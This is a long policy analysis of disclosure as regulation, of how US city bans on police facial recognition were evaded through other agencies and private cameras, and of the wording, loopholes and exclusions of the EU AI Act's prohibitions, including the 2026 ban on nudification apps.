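The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that the Los Angeles restaurant grades work, because anyone can understand a letter in a window. But they doubt that many complicated choices can be reduced to a grade, and they expect legislators to keep adding to any label that starts out simple.

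Their criticism is roughly right for notices that ask people to protect themselves by choosing well. But a notice can also help people contest a decision. Someone who learns that software rejected her application can demand an explanation or take the employer to court. Without the notice, she wouldn't know there was anything to contest. She doesn't have to understand the software to contest the decision, but she does need a law that gives her a claim.

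### Telling the public

Disclosure can work even if most people never read what is published. A few persistent reporters, researchers or campaigners are enough, but even a complete register has no effect if none of them reads it. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 article, argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without "a critical audience".

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* offers a more fundamental critique, listing ten limits of transparency as an ideal. It challenges the assumption that seeing a system means understanding it and being able to control it. Google's engineers had complete access to the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and they still couldn't pinpoint the fault. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone reads its code. An organisation can also bury the important document among thousands of trivial ones. Exposure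 shames only organisations that are vulnerable to shame, and data brokers, for example, have not been.

Much of this criticism applies far less to publishing facts about use than to publishing code. People can learn from a register that the police have bought a neural network, or from an audit that a system rejects more women than men, without understanding how the software works. Ananny and Crawford themselves recommend a similar approach, looking across a system at the people and institutions around the software rather than inside it. Their point about power is harder to answer. Voters may learn from published information that an agency is misusing a tool, but they still have to win an election or a lawsuit to stop it.

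The California report acknowledges that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or redress. It still favours publication over private reporting, because governments, the media, researchers and civil society can then work from the same facts. It also acknowledges the objections that publication can reveal personal data, security weaknesses and trade secrets, though it says the privacy problem is small for most of the information in question.

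### Telling a regulator

Those objections are weaker when the information goes only to a regulator, which can keep it confidential. Most criticisms of notices also don't apply to reports made to a regulator, because its staff read reports as part of their job, can ask follow-up questions, and can compare one company with the rest of its industry. The argument from ignorance is also strongest here, because a regulator that learns about a new use may be able to restrict it, or at least ask the legislature to.

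Information reported to a regulator may never reach the public. Fung, Weil and colleagues write that most of what American companies traditionally reported made "a one-way trip to Washington" or a state capital and stayed scattered in government files. The public had a right to see much of it but rarely could. If a regulator ignores a warning because it is timid, short of staff or too friendly with the industry, nobody outside can tell. The non-public part of the EU's database, which holds the entries for policing and migration, carries this risk.

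Disclosure of some systems may not help even an expert reader. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes secrecy that disclosure can fix from secrecy it can't. If a company hides how its sentencing software works by calling it a trade secret, a government can restore oversight by forcing the company to disclose it. Disclosure fails when the system learns from what its overseers disclose and adapts, because the report then describes behaviour that the system has already changed.

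## Whether city bans stopped police use of facial recognition

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition took effect in July 2019, so there are more than seven years of police conduct to judge it by. Bans like it seem to have stopped police departments from using the software themselves, but some officers still got results through other people. How often that happened is uncertain, because officers who do it have good reason not to record it.

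### What three cities forbid

The ban in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) applies to city officials, departments, boards and commissions. The district attorney and the sheriff are exempt from it when they investigate or prosecute, if they certify in writing that they need a particular tool and explain how the rules would obstruct them. They can withhold the explanation by declaring that giving it would obstruct their work. The ban does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.

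The Board explained in the ordinance that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". The supervisors made this judgment once so that the police would not make it case by case.

The ban covers both the software and any information obtained from it, so an officer can't stay within the law by having somebody else run the search. But it covers only identification by face. Software that recognises people by voice, iris or gait falls under the city's approval rule for surveillance technology, so a department can ask to use it. The same chapter of the code lets departments use unapproved surveillance tools for up to seven days in an emergency, but probably not face recognition, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

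Enforcement depends largely on lawsuits. Under the 2019 ordinance, anyone could sue the city, though not the individual officer, after giving it notice and 30 days to fix the violation. A plaintiff who wins gets a court order and legal costs. The ordinance doesn't list damages, so a person whose face the police have already searched has little to gain by suing.

Within six months the Board loosened the rule. Many phones have face recognition built in, and a strict ban on possessing it would have covered ordinary office equipment. A December amendment to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) let departments keep such devices if they can't delete the function and don't use it. It also narrowed the ban to technology on "City-issued" software and devices and ruled out lawsuits over any violation that a department corrects within 30 days of a complaint. A finished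 search is hard to correct, but a court might decide that a department's promise not to do it again leaves nothing to sue over.

The ban probably also applies when an officer asks a neighbouring town to run the search on its own computer, although the officer could argue that the computer isn't "City-issued". The San Francisco Board of Supervisors excuses a department that receives a face match by accident only if the department didn't ask for one, and that condition would be pointless if asking were lawful. An officer who runs a search on a personal phone has a better argument that the ban doesn't apply, since the city didn't issue the phone.

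Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020, banning facial recognition by private businesses open to the public, such as restaurants, as well as by the police, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. The one exception is for businesses and agencies that say they need the technology to comply with another law. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before, and the Portland Business Alliance asked for exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. Covering businesses also affects policing, because it prevents shops from running facial recognition and giving the matches to the police.

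Pittsburgh's ban, passed the same month, is much weaker because it "shall not affect activities related to databases, programs, and technology" that another government body runs. Council member Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest and told the meeting, "This does not stop facial recognition."

In 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities or counties in 11 states with bans on police use of facial recognition, plus a statewide ban in Vermont, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. This count is a poor measure of how much the bans restrict police, since a ban like Pittsburgh's counts as much as one like Portland's.

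### What reporters found

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from two news investigations. In early 2021 The Markup, a news site that covers technology, examined 17 bans by reading official documents and talking to local officials. In six of the cities, officials acknowledged that the police could still get information from facial recognition, though by different routes:

- Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that other government bodies operate.
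- Boston's police may have access through other agencies, according to the office of the councillor who wrote the ban.
- In Alameda, California, an assistant city manager testified that the software could help in a crime spree involving the FBI, although the city wouldn't buy or directly seek it.
- Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use face recognition that businesses provided.
- Easthampton, Massachusetts, takes the opposite line, accepting such evidence from other police agencies but not from businesses.
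- The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said that her department could use results from both.

These statements about what the police think they may do don't prove that a search took place. The lack of similar statements from the other eleven cities doesn't show that police there comply, since officials may simply have said less. In Northampton, even the existence of a loophole is disputed. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told The Markup that the ordinance forbids the police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and contains no exceptions. Even if he is right, the police chief's belief that there is a loophole probably matters more until somebody sues.

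The other investigation, by The Washington Post, reported in May 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the ban. According to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024), the reporters got police documents through public records requests and from anonymous sources. Some of the requests went to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves law enforcement agencies across the region, and others went to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match. In Austin, Texas, the police had recorded 13 requests to a neighbouring department, some of which led to arrests.

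Both numbers are minimums. A records request turns up only what somebody wrote down, kept and agreed to release, and a favour asked by phone may leave no record. Police have left facial recognition out of their paperwork even where it is legal. Miami's arrest reports for protesters identified by the software mentioned only "investigative means", and police in Jacksonville, Florida, didn't disclose in their report that they had used it to identify a man who sold $50 worth of cocaine. Officers in a city with a ban have a stronger reason not to mention it. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the Post that "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." He was well placed to know, though he was giving an impression rather than a count.

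The two cities also aren't representative of the others with bans. They are among the largest, and their officers can turn to many nearby departments that can run face searches. Police in a small town may need such searches less often, or may have closer ties to the one nearby department that can run them. The Post's figures don't show which of these is true.

### Ways round a ban

The simplest way around a ban is to ask another agency to run the search, and Austin is the clearest case. Leander, a suburb half an hour north, has no ban and subscribes to Clearview AI. Austin officers emailed search requests to David Wilson, a Leander officer, who ran several through Leander's account and emailed back most of the results. Clearview forbids police customers to share their accounts, and its chief executive promised to try to stop them exporting results, but neither the rule nor the promise had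 prevented this.

Austin's ban covers information obtained from facial recognition as well as the technology itself, with certain exceptions. Unless an exception applied, these requests probably breached the ban. The same request would be lawful in Pittsburgh because the ordinance's wording allows it, a problem the city could fix with an amendment. Austin's problem is harder to fix because its ban already had the necessary wording and the city hadn't been aware of the complaint, according to a statement relayed by Biometric Update.

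Police can also receive a match they didn't ask for. In 2020 the San Francisco police sent out a bulletin asking for help identifying a photographed suspect who had fired a gun. The regional intelligence centre ran the picture through face-matching software and sent back a name. The centre isn't a city department, so the ban doesn't apply to it. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that it runs such a search whenever it gets an identification request. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," he said.

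City officials objected when they learned of the case. The police replied that several officers had already recognised the suspect, and a spokesman said that the department would not be able to use face recognition identifications in future. San Francisco's exception for accidental receipt may have excused the first match. A second would be much harder to call accidental, because the police now know what the centre does with a photograph. But the ordinance doesn't forbid them to send out bulletins, which they need to do their job.

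Even a department that wants to comply may sometimes break a ban without knowing it. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts pointed out that police can have trouble tracing where a tip came from and being sure that no face search was involved. For example, a store's security guard can just give them a name.

The largest known workaround relied on private cameras. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, has put more than 200 facial recognition cameras on businesses and homes in New Orleans. The cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist that the ACLU describes as secretive and privately maintained. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reported that the system alerted officers to possible matches in real time through a phone app. The alerts went on for about two years, and The Marshall Project (2025) reports that police used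 the technology in dozens of arrests.

New Orleans had already relaxed its ban in 2022 to let the police use facial recognition in investigations of violent crime, provided that a human operator checked the result before anyone acted on it, according to The Register's *Show us your face* (2025). Project NOLA's alerts went well beyond that. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls them a clear violation, because the 2022 rule allowed only searches in specific cases and the cameras scanned everyone. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana similarly told Michigan Public (2025) that the law allowed facial recognition, but not live facial recognition from a third party. Project NOLA's head, Bryan Lagarde, says he was open about the system from the start.

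The police paused their use of the alerts in April 2025, while the Post was asking questions. The alerts broke the rule even as relaxed in 2022, so the relaxation alone does not explain their use. Many bans would also have trouble covering this arrangement. The non-profit owned the cameras, kept the list and ran the matches, so a rule that forbids the police only to buy or operate the technology would not apply to it. A rule that also forbids them to use the results, as San Francisco's does, should cover it.

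Police can also get around a ban by tracking people by features other than their faces. In 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on Track, a tool from the video-analytics company Veritone that follows a person through footage by build, hair, clothing and accessories. San Francisco bans only identification "based on an individual's face", so a tool like Track falls outside the ban. It would probably still need approval as surveillance technology, though under Proposition E the police could start using it before getting that approval.

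If a department bought Track because its city had banned facial recognition, that would be the kind of definitional evasion Schneier warned about. The motive would be hard to prove, because Track is also useful where there is no ban, for example when a suspect wears a mask. Track is at best a partial substitute for facial recognition. It can follow a stranger in a red coat across several cameras, but it can't easily identify them, because people change their clothes and no state keeps clothing records to compare the footage with.

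City bans can't bind federal agents. Portland's ban, for example, has an exception that lets Customs and Border Protection use facial recognition at the airport. This limit has mattered more since 2025, when immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from a photo of their face. Agents can use the app even in cities that bar their own police from using facial recognition.

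Only Congress can close that gap. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that five Democratic members reintroduced a bill on 25 September 2026 to stop federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition systems. The bill would also withhold certain grants from states that don't pass matching bans. Crockford argued in 2021 that a federal restriction would work best. The cases since then mostly support that view, because nearly all of them depended on someone outside the city's authority.

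### Retreats and new bans

The record is mixed on prohibitionists' claim that a ban withstands pressure better than a rule that officials apply case by case. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's authorisation, and the legislature authorised it, with conditions, the following year. New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022. In Massachusetts, Governor Charlie Baker insisted on exceptions before agreeing to sign a statewide restriction in 2020, and after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, he argued that such events showed why police needed the tool.

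In each of these cases, legislators moved from a ban, or a proposed one, towards a permission rule. This is a smaller retreat than repeal, but it gives up what prohibitionists value most, a limit that nobody has to argue over.

San Francisco has kept its ban on police use of facial recognition, though Proposition E loosened the surrounding rules on surveillance technology. In July 2026 the Board of Supervisors was set to consider a large bill with a provision that would further reduce oversight of this technology (Bultman 2026, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*). The public would learn about substitutes for facial recognition, such as body tracking, through the approval process. If the police can try body tracking before that happens, the ban may restrict them less than it seems to.

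There has also been movement toward bans, most strikingly in Milwaukee. In February 2026, more than 60 residents came to a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission, where commissioners learned that the police had kept using facial recognition while a policy for it was still in draft. The commission took no formal action, but less than 24 hours later the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, announced a ban, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026).

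The department called it a voluntary moratorium and said it still believed the technology was useful for finding leads on violent criminals. In a statement reproduced in WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026), the department gave public trust as the reason and referred to "national circumstances", presumably federal immigration enforcement. The county sheriff's office then said it wouldn't use the technology either, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee County Sheriff's Office won't use facial recognition tech*.

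Milwaukee's ban is an internal directive, not an ordinance, so the chief who issued it can presumably withdraw it. It also applies only to future searches. Blake (2026), in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, found in September that cases involving past searches were still in the courts, where some defence lawyers were raising questions about accuracy and what the police had disclosed.

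A bill before the New York City Council would extend the idea to private businesses. It would bar stores, arenas, concert venues and other businesses open to the public from identifying customers by face, iris, voice, fingerprint or gait, and from selling or sharing the data. Customers could sue for damages of up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation, which would give them far more reason to bring a case than San Francisco's ordinance does. Because the bill lists several body features, it would also be harder to evade by switching technique, though it wouldn't cover identification by clothing.

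*Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the bill had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, but not of the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, whose backing it needs. The bill apparently hadn't passed by 13 November, when S.T.O.P., a New York privacy group, congratulated the Council on banning the use of customers' data to set prices and renewed its call for a ban on face recognition in the same kinds of business. Concern for immigrants is part of the reason for the campaign, according to *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026). Shahana Hanif, the bill's main sponsor, fears that leaked face data could reach federal immigration authorities, though she concedes that this is theoretical.

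Some cities are now banning other surveillance tools. In October 2026 Tempe became the first city in Arizona, and one of the first in the country, to ban automated licence-plate readers, according to *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras* (De Young, 2026). This is roughly what would follow from Schneier's criticism, since a city that has banned facial recognition finds that the police can track cars instead and has to legislate again.

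### Wrongful arrests and unsolved crimes

By May 2024 the Post had found at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, whom police had arrested after a facial recognition search. The number has probably grown. Mills reports that the ACLU filed two more wrongful-arrest suits in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida.

The seven known cases are few for a country where so many police departments can run face searches, but this count is also a minimum. Police and prosecutors don't present face searches as evidence in court, and in many places prosecutors don't have to tell defendants that an algorithm identified them. Someone who is wrongly arrested and released may never learn that a face search led the police to them. Without the total number of searches, nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases.

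A city's ban protects people only from that city's police. Randal Reid, whose case the ACLU raised when it criticized New Orleans, spent days in jail in Georgia because of a false match made in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A ban in his home town would not have protected him. Bans on police use also don't cover mistakes made by stores' facial recognition systems. The Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition after its system repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters. A Texas man who was falsely arrested sued Macy's, alleging that a misidentification by its system led to the arrest.

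A ban can also leave crimes unsolved that police would have solved with the software. The evidence on this from the cities is mostly a list of uses. Some of Austin's requests led to arrests. New Orleans police used Project NOLA's network after the New Year's attack of 2025, which killed 14 people, and again when ten prisoners escaped from the city jail that May. None of this shows how many of the suspects would have stayed free without facial recognition. In San Francisco the five known searches found nobody, so forbidding them would not have hurt those investigations, but five searches are too few to show that future ones would also fail.

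The bans' effect on crime would be hard to study. Only about twenty places have bans, several had barely used the technology beforehand, and many passed their laws around 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting crime rates across the country. Official records won't help much. San Francisco requires departments to include crime statistics and other evidence of effectiveness in their annual reports on approved surveillance tools, but departments don't file these reports for banned tools.

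The harm from facial recognition is probably easier to see than the harm from banning it. A man jailed for a robbery he didn't commit can sue, and reporters will cover the lawsuit, but the victim of an unsolved burglary can't know whether a face search would have caught the burglar. This is a reason not to treat the shortage of evidence about lost arrests as evidence that there were none.

### How much use the bans prevented

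San Francisco's police stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, two years before the city banned it, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. It is therefore fairer to compare the department's use since the ban with what it would have done without one than to compare searches before and after 2019, which would show almost no effect. Other departments' behaviour suggests that San Francisco's would have started again. Police in Leander, a suburb, had their own Clearview account, and Milwaukee's police kept searching without a finished policy until a room full of residents objected.

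San Francisco's officers are known to have asked for five searches in nearly five years, or about one a year. Even if the true number were ten times higher, roughly ten a year would still be occasional use for a big-city police force. The bans seem to have worked mainly by making searches harder and riskier to get. A department with its own subscription can run a search in minutes, even for a minor crime, but an officer who has to find a willing colleague in another town and risk a scandal is more likely to save the request for a serious case.

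Counting requests may miss some searches, however. If the regional centre runs a face search on every photograph it receives, the number of searches done for San Francisco depends on how many bulletins its police send out, which could be far more than ten a year. A match found this way may never be recorded in a file as facial recognition. This uncertainty is the weakest point in any estimate of the ban's effect, and a determined reporter or auditor could probably resolve it by comparing the centre's search logs with the city's reports.

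On the available evidence, the bans probably prevented most of the routine searches that police in these cities would otherwise have run themselves. They did less to stop investigators on serious cases from asking a contact in a neighboring department to run a search. New Orleans is the main reason for caution, because police there used live facial recognition heavily for two years despite the city's rule, through cameras they didn't own.

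The bans made this conduct unlawful, but city enforcement did not uncover any of these cases. The San Francisco match appeared in a criminal case, and reporters found the requests in San Francisco and Austin through public records laws and anonymous sources. In New Orleans, the police stopped when a newspaper started asking questions.

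## How the EU AI Act words its prohibitions, and what falls outside them

Police could get around the American city bans mostly by getting face matches from people the ordinances didn't bind. The EU's prohibitions bind companies as well as public bodies, so outsourcing the work is a less effective way around them. Their weakness is in the wording, because most of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act apply only to systems that meet all of several conditions.

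Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has forbidden nine practices:

1. manipulating or deceiving people in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm
2. exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
3. social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
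4. predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits
5. building face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
6. inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
7. sorting people by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
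8. live facial recognition, or similar identification, by police in public places, with exceptions
9. generating realistic intimate material of a real person without consent, or child sexual abuse material

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the first eight prohibitions over more than 130 pages. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, which supporters of bans hoped to avoid. Officials enforcing these bans seldom have to weigh benefits against harms, but they must check that every condition is met.

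### A call centre that listens to its staff

The emotion recognition ban applies only when four conditions are met. The software must infer an emotion, it must use biometric data (measurements of the body or of physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm), the setting must be a workplace or a school, and the purpose must be neither medical nor safety-related. A call centre that uses software to listen to its agents and score each one's frustration meets all four conditions and is breaking the law.

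If the vendor changes the product to score the messages that agents type to customers, the ban no longer applies, because the words people choose are not a measurement of their bodies. This is true even if the manager sees the same frustration score. The vendor could also keep the voice analysis and drop the inference. The Act's preamble excludes readily apparent features such as a raised voice, as long as the software doesn't use them to infer an emotion. It may therefore be lawful for the software to report that an agent raised her voice fourteen times but not that she was angry, although any manager could infer her anger from that report.

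Next, the vendor uses the software on customers instead. Under the Commission's guidelines, which use this example, Article 5 bars a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by voice but not its customers' anger. However, a supervisor who learns that one agent's callers always hang up furious has also learned something about the agent. The ban refers to emotions in the area of the workplace, which could arguably cover a customer whose voice reaches a call centre, and a court might one day read it that way.

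The call centre could also describe the tool as a wellbeing measure, but this is less likely to work because, under the guidelines, the medical and safety exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress. The European Commission says that the prohibition applies to an employer even if the vendor's terms of use rule out emotion tracking, and that "use" includes misuse nobody could have foreseen. Having a human review each score would not make the tool lawful, because the inference itself is prohibited.

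A tool that avoids this ban usually falls under a disclosure regime instead, although most of that regime's duties won't apply until December 2027. Emotion recognition outside work and education is a high-risk use, and deployers must inform the people exposed to it. The text version would probably be high-risk as well, because the Act has a separate category for software that monitors workers' performance.

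### Crime prediction and the word "solely"

The crime prediction ban covers software that assesses the risk of a person committing an offence "based solely on profiling or personality traits and characteristics". Police software that scored residents by age, debts and place of birth would violate the ban. If the police added a witness statement that put someone near a burglary, the score would no longer be based solely on a profile. The Act also expressly allows software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

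It is unclear how much the added fact has to matter. If "solely" is read literally, a program that used forty personal characteristics and one trivial fact would escape the ban, which would then forbid almost nothing. A court would more likely ask whether the fact made a real difference to the score. That test is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how the model works, and the vendor and the police know far more about that than the person being scored does.

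The guidelines list other predictions that fall outside the ban. One is predicting where crime will happen rather than who will commit it, though residents may not notice much difference if officers respond by stopping everyone on a street the software has marked. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about companies or about administrative offences. This last exclusion could make the same tool lawful in one country and unlawful in another, because national law determines whether an offence is criminal or administrative. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds its own software to predict fraud by people who receive a household allowance. If national law treats such fraud as an administrative offence, this ban may not apply, though the separate ban on social scoring still might.

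Legislators included "solely" because, without it, the ban could have covered any program that helps detectives rank suspects they already have evidence against. A word like "mainly" would have covered more profiling, but every case would then have involved an argument about how much of the assessment was based on profiling.

### Live facial recognition

The Act's term for live facial recognition is "real-time remote biometric identification", which also includes identification by features such as gait. The Act bans its use for law enforcement in places open to the public. With authorisation, police may still use it to search for certain victims or missing people, prevent a specific threat such as a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in specified serious crimes. The ban covers only use, so companies can still sell live facial recognition to police forces, though the Act bars them from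 marketing software for reading employees' emotions.

"Real-time" is the condition that matters most in practice. The Act's definition includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by holding footage for ten seconds, but it doesn't define how long a delay must be to fall outside the ban. Police who film a demonstration and search the recording the next day are using retrospective facial recognition, which is high-risk but lawful. Someone deciding whether to march would probably not care much whether police identify her that day or the next, so most of the deterrent effect that worries Selinger and Hartzog would survive the ban. Live use is still arguably worse, because it lets officers stop people on the spot and necessarily scans everyone who walks past, while a retrospective search can start from one suspect's photograph.

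The EU ban is narrower than San Francisco's ordinance, which forbids both live and retrospective facial recognition. It would not cover searches that start from a picture of a suspect, like those San Francisco's officers asked neighbouring police forces to run. The live alerts in New Orleans probably would breach it. The private ownership of those cameras would matter less than it did in New Orleans, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do on the police's behalf. A supermarket that scans for known shoplifters for its own purposes is outside the ban, but data protection law still applies to it.

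The ban can vary between EU countries. The European Commission notes that Ireland can choose not to apply the rules on live identification by police, and that Denmark can choose not to fully apply the prohibitions based on the EU's data protection powers. Those prohibitions include the rules on crime prediction and biometric sorting by police. Both countries negotiated these opt-outs from EU justice policy long before anyone proposed an AI law.

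### National security and other exclusions

Other systems fall outside Article 5 because the whole Act doesn't apply to them. The most important exclusion is for AI marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. It depends on the purpose rather than the type of organisation, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency but not a police force doing ordinary police work.

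The word "exclusively" is strict for sellers, so a company that offers the same face recognition system to intelligence services and police must comply with the Act. But the European Commission adds that this should not affect national security bodies' ability to use the system. An intelligence service could therefore run live facial recognition in a square where the police may not, with the same cameras and software.

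National security and law enforcement are hard to separate in terrorism cases. The Court of Justice includes preventing terrorist activities in its definition of national security, while the Act lists a terrorist threat among the exceptions that let police use live recognition. The same threat could therefore justify using the technology under the Act's safeguards or outside the Act without them. The Court has held that invoking national security doesn't by itself free a state from EU law, and that road safety and the administration of justice are not national security. But a court can reject a national security claim only if someone brings a case, and people seldom find out that an intelligence service has scanned them.

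The Act also doesn't apply to foreign authorities that use AI while cooperating with European police under an international agreement, provided the agreement adequately protects fundamental rights. This exclusion resembles the favours American police departments do for one another. It is better than Pittsburgh's exemption for other agencies' databases, because the European force that receives a result remains responsible for using it lawfully. But it leaves open whether merely asking a foreign authority to run a search would be a breach.

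Research and testing before a product reaches the market are also outside the Act, but street trials are covered. In the guidelines' example, a city that recruits volunteers to test face recognition during carnival must follow the normal rules or use one of the Act's special testing procedures. The duties of deployers don't apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes, such as a householder with a face-recognising door camera.

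### The ban that legislators added in 2026

A list of forbidden practices can miss serious harms, such as those caused by nudification apps. Before the amendment, the European Commission examined whether the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities already covered these apps. It concluded that they didn't, since such apps "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour". A man who puts a colleague's photograph into one seriously harms her, but the app hasn't manipulated her into doing anything.

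The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) filled the gap by adding two points to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, with an exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

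Under a new paragraph, a provider can break these bans in two ways. The first is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The second is to offer a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and for which that material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

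The first way covers a website that promises to make nude images of anyone. The second could cover a face-swapping app advertised by its maker for holiday photos, if ordinary users can repeatedly use it to make nudes of real people. A general image generator with good filters should fall outside the ban even if one user gets past them with an elaborate trick, as long as the provider responds when it learns of the trick.

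The second way is the new one. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose comes from what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a ban that depends on intended purpose gives the provider a reason to describe only innocent uses. The new test depends on what the system can be made to do and what the provider has done to prevent it, so adding a disclaimer or pointing to the tool's many other uses is not enough. In effect, a provider may sell an image generator only if it takes adequate precautions.

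A deployer still breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. A designer who uses an image generator with weak safeguards to make advertisements does not break it, and neither does someone who produces a nude by accident.

The ban has several gaps, most of them deliberate. It doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, people nobody could identify, or edits that don't make an existing picture more explicit, such as brightening it. It also leaves out realistic images of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible. An app that shows a real classmate in her underwear may therefore fall outside the ban, depending on how much it reveals, though she may well find the picture almost as humiliating as a nude. The regulation does close one likely loophole by judging realism on how credibly the material depicts the person, so setting a nude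 somewhere implausible, such as the moon, doesn't exempt it.

How the ban on nudification apps applies to private individuals is less clear. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, which seems to include a teenager making pictures at home. Under the Commission's earlier guidelines, criminal activity should not count as purely personal, so whether the ban covers the teenager may depend on whether national criminal law forbids making the image.

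### What counts as adequate

The harder disputes concern companies that never wanted to make such material. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. But the operative text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" that output.

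Those two standards may differ a good deal. If the best available filter misses one forbidden request in a thousand, a service that received 100,000 such requests would still produce 100 pictures. Most people would not call that reliable prevention, though the preamble suggests that the provider has complied. That seems fair to the provider, but it means the standard rises as the industry's filters improve, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be adequate a year later.

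A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can watch for abuse and tighten the filters. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy and the developer can't repair it. If a user can switch off the filter by deleting a line of code, that is hardly a "significant technical modification", and the developer would need to build protection into the model itself. If the user has to retrain the model on pornography, the developer has a much better defence. Many cases will fall between these two. The regulation doesn't exempt open-source developers, but what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer released the system.

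AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, supported the ban while legislators were negotiating it. In its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard, so the law should punish only providers who lack adequate ones. They wanted liability to fall on any third party that strips the protections out of a model and builds a nudification app on it. They also asked for apps that edit pictures of real people to obtain those people's consent, with exceptions for art and satire.

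They got most of what they wanted on liability in the final text, though it requires providers to anticipate foreseeable ways around their safeguards. They got less on consent, where only systems intended for intimate material have to include a reliable means of collecting and proving the depicted person's consent. A box in which the user ticks "I have permission" presumably would not be enough, since the depicted person never sees it.

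Other campaigners wanted the ban to go further. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members in deepfake pornography or associated them with it, and 46 of the 50 were women. For 22 members, the search led to what the paper calls gateway sites, which put links to AI tools on a page with the politician's name, biography or portrait. Because a gateway site doesn't generate anything, its owner can argue that it is neither the provider nor the deployer of an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

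The ban is milder for businesses than its listing alongside social scoring suggests. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that it interferes with the freedom to conduct a business, but said that providers of general tools need only take reasonable and adequate measures. The "state of the art" standard may still alarm a small developer, because the companies that define it have far more money for safety work. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they knew the regulator's final interpretation.

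### How the list gets longer

The Act requires the European Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year. In its first review, published in May 2026, the Commission said it would add a practice only if it undermines EU values or fundamental rights in a way the current list doesn't cover, and if other EU laws don't already address the problem. On the second criterion, it rejected one government's proposal to ban AI systems intended to make malware, because cybersecurity law already seemed to cover the risk.

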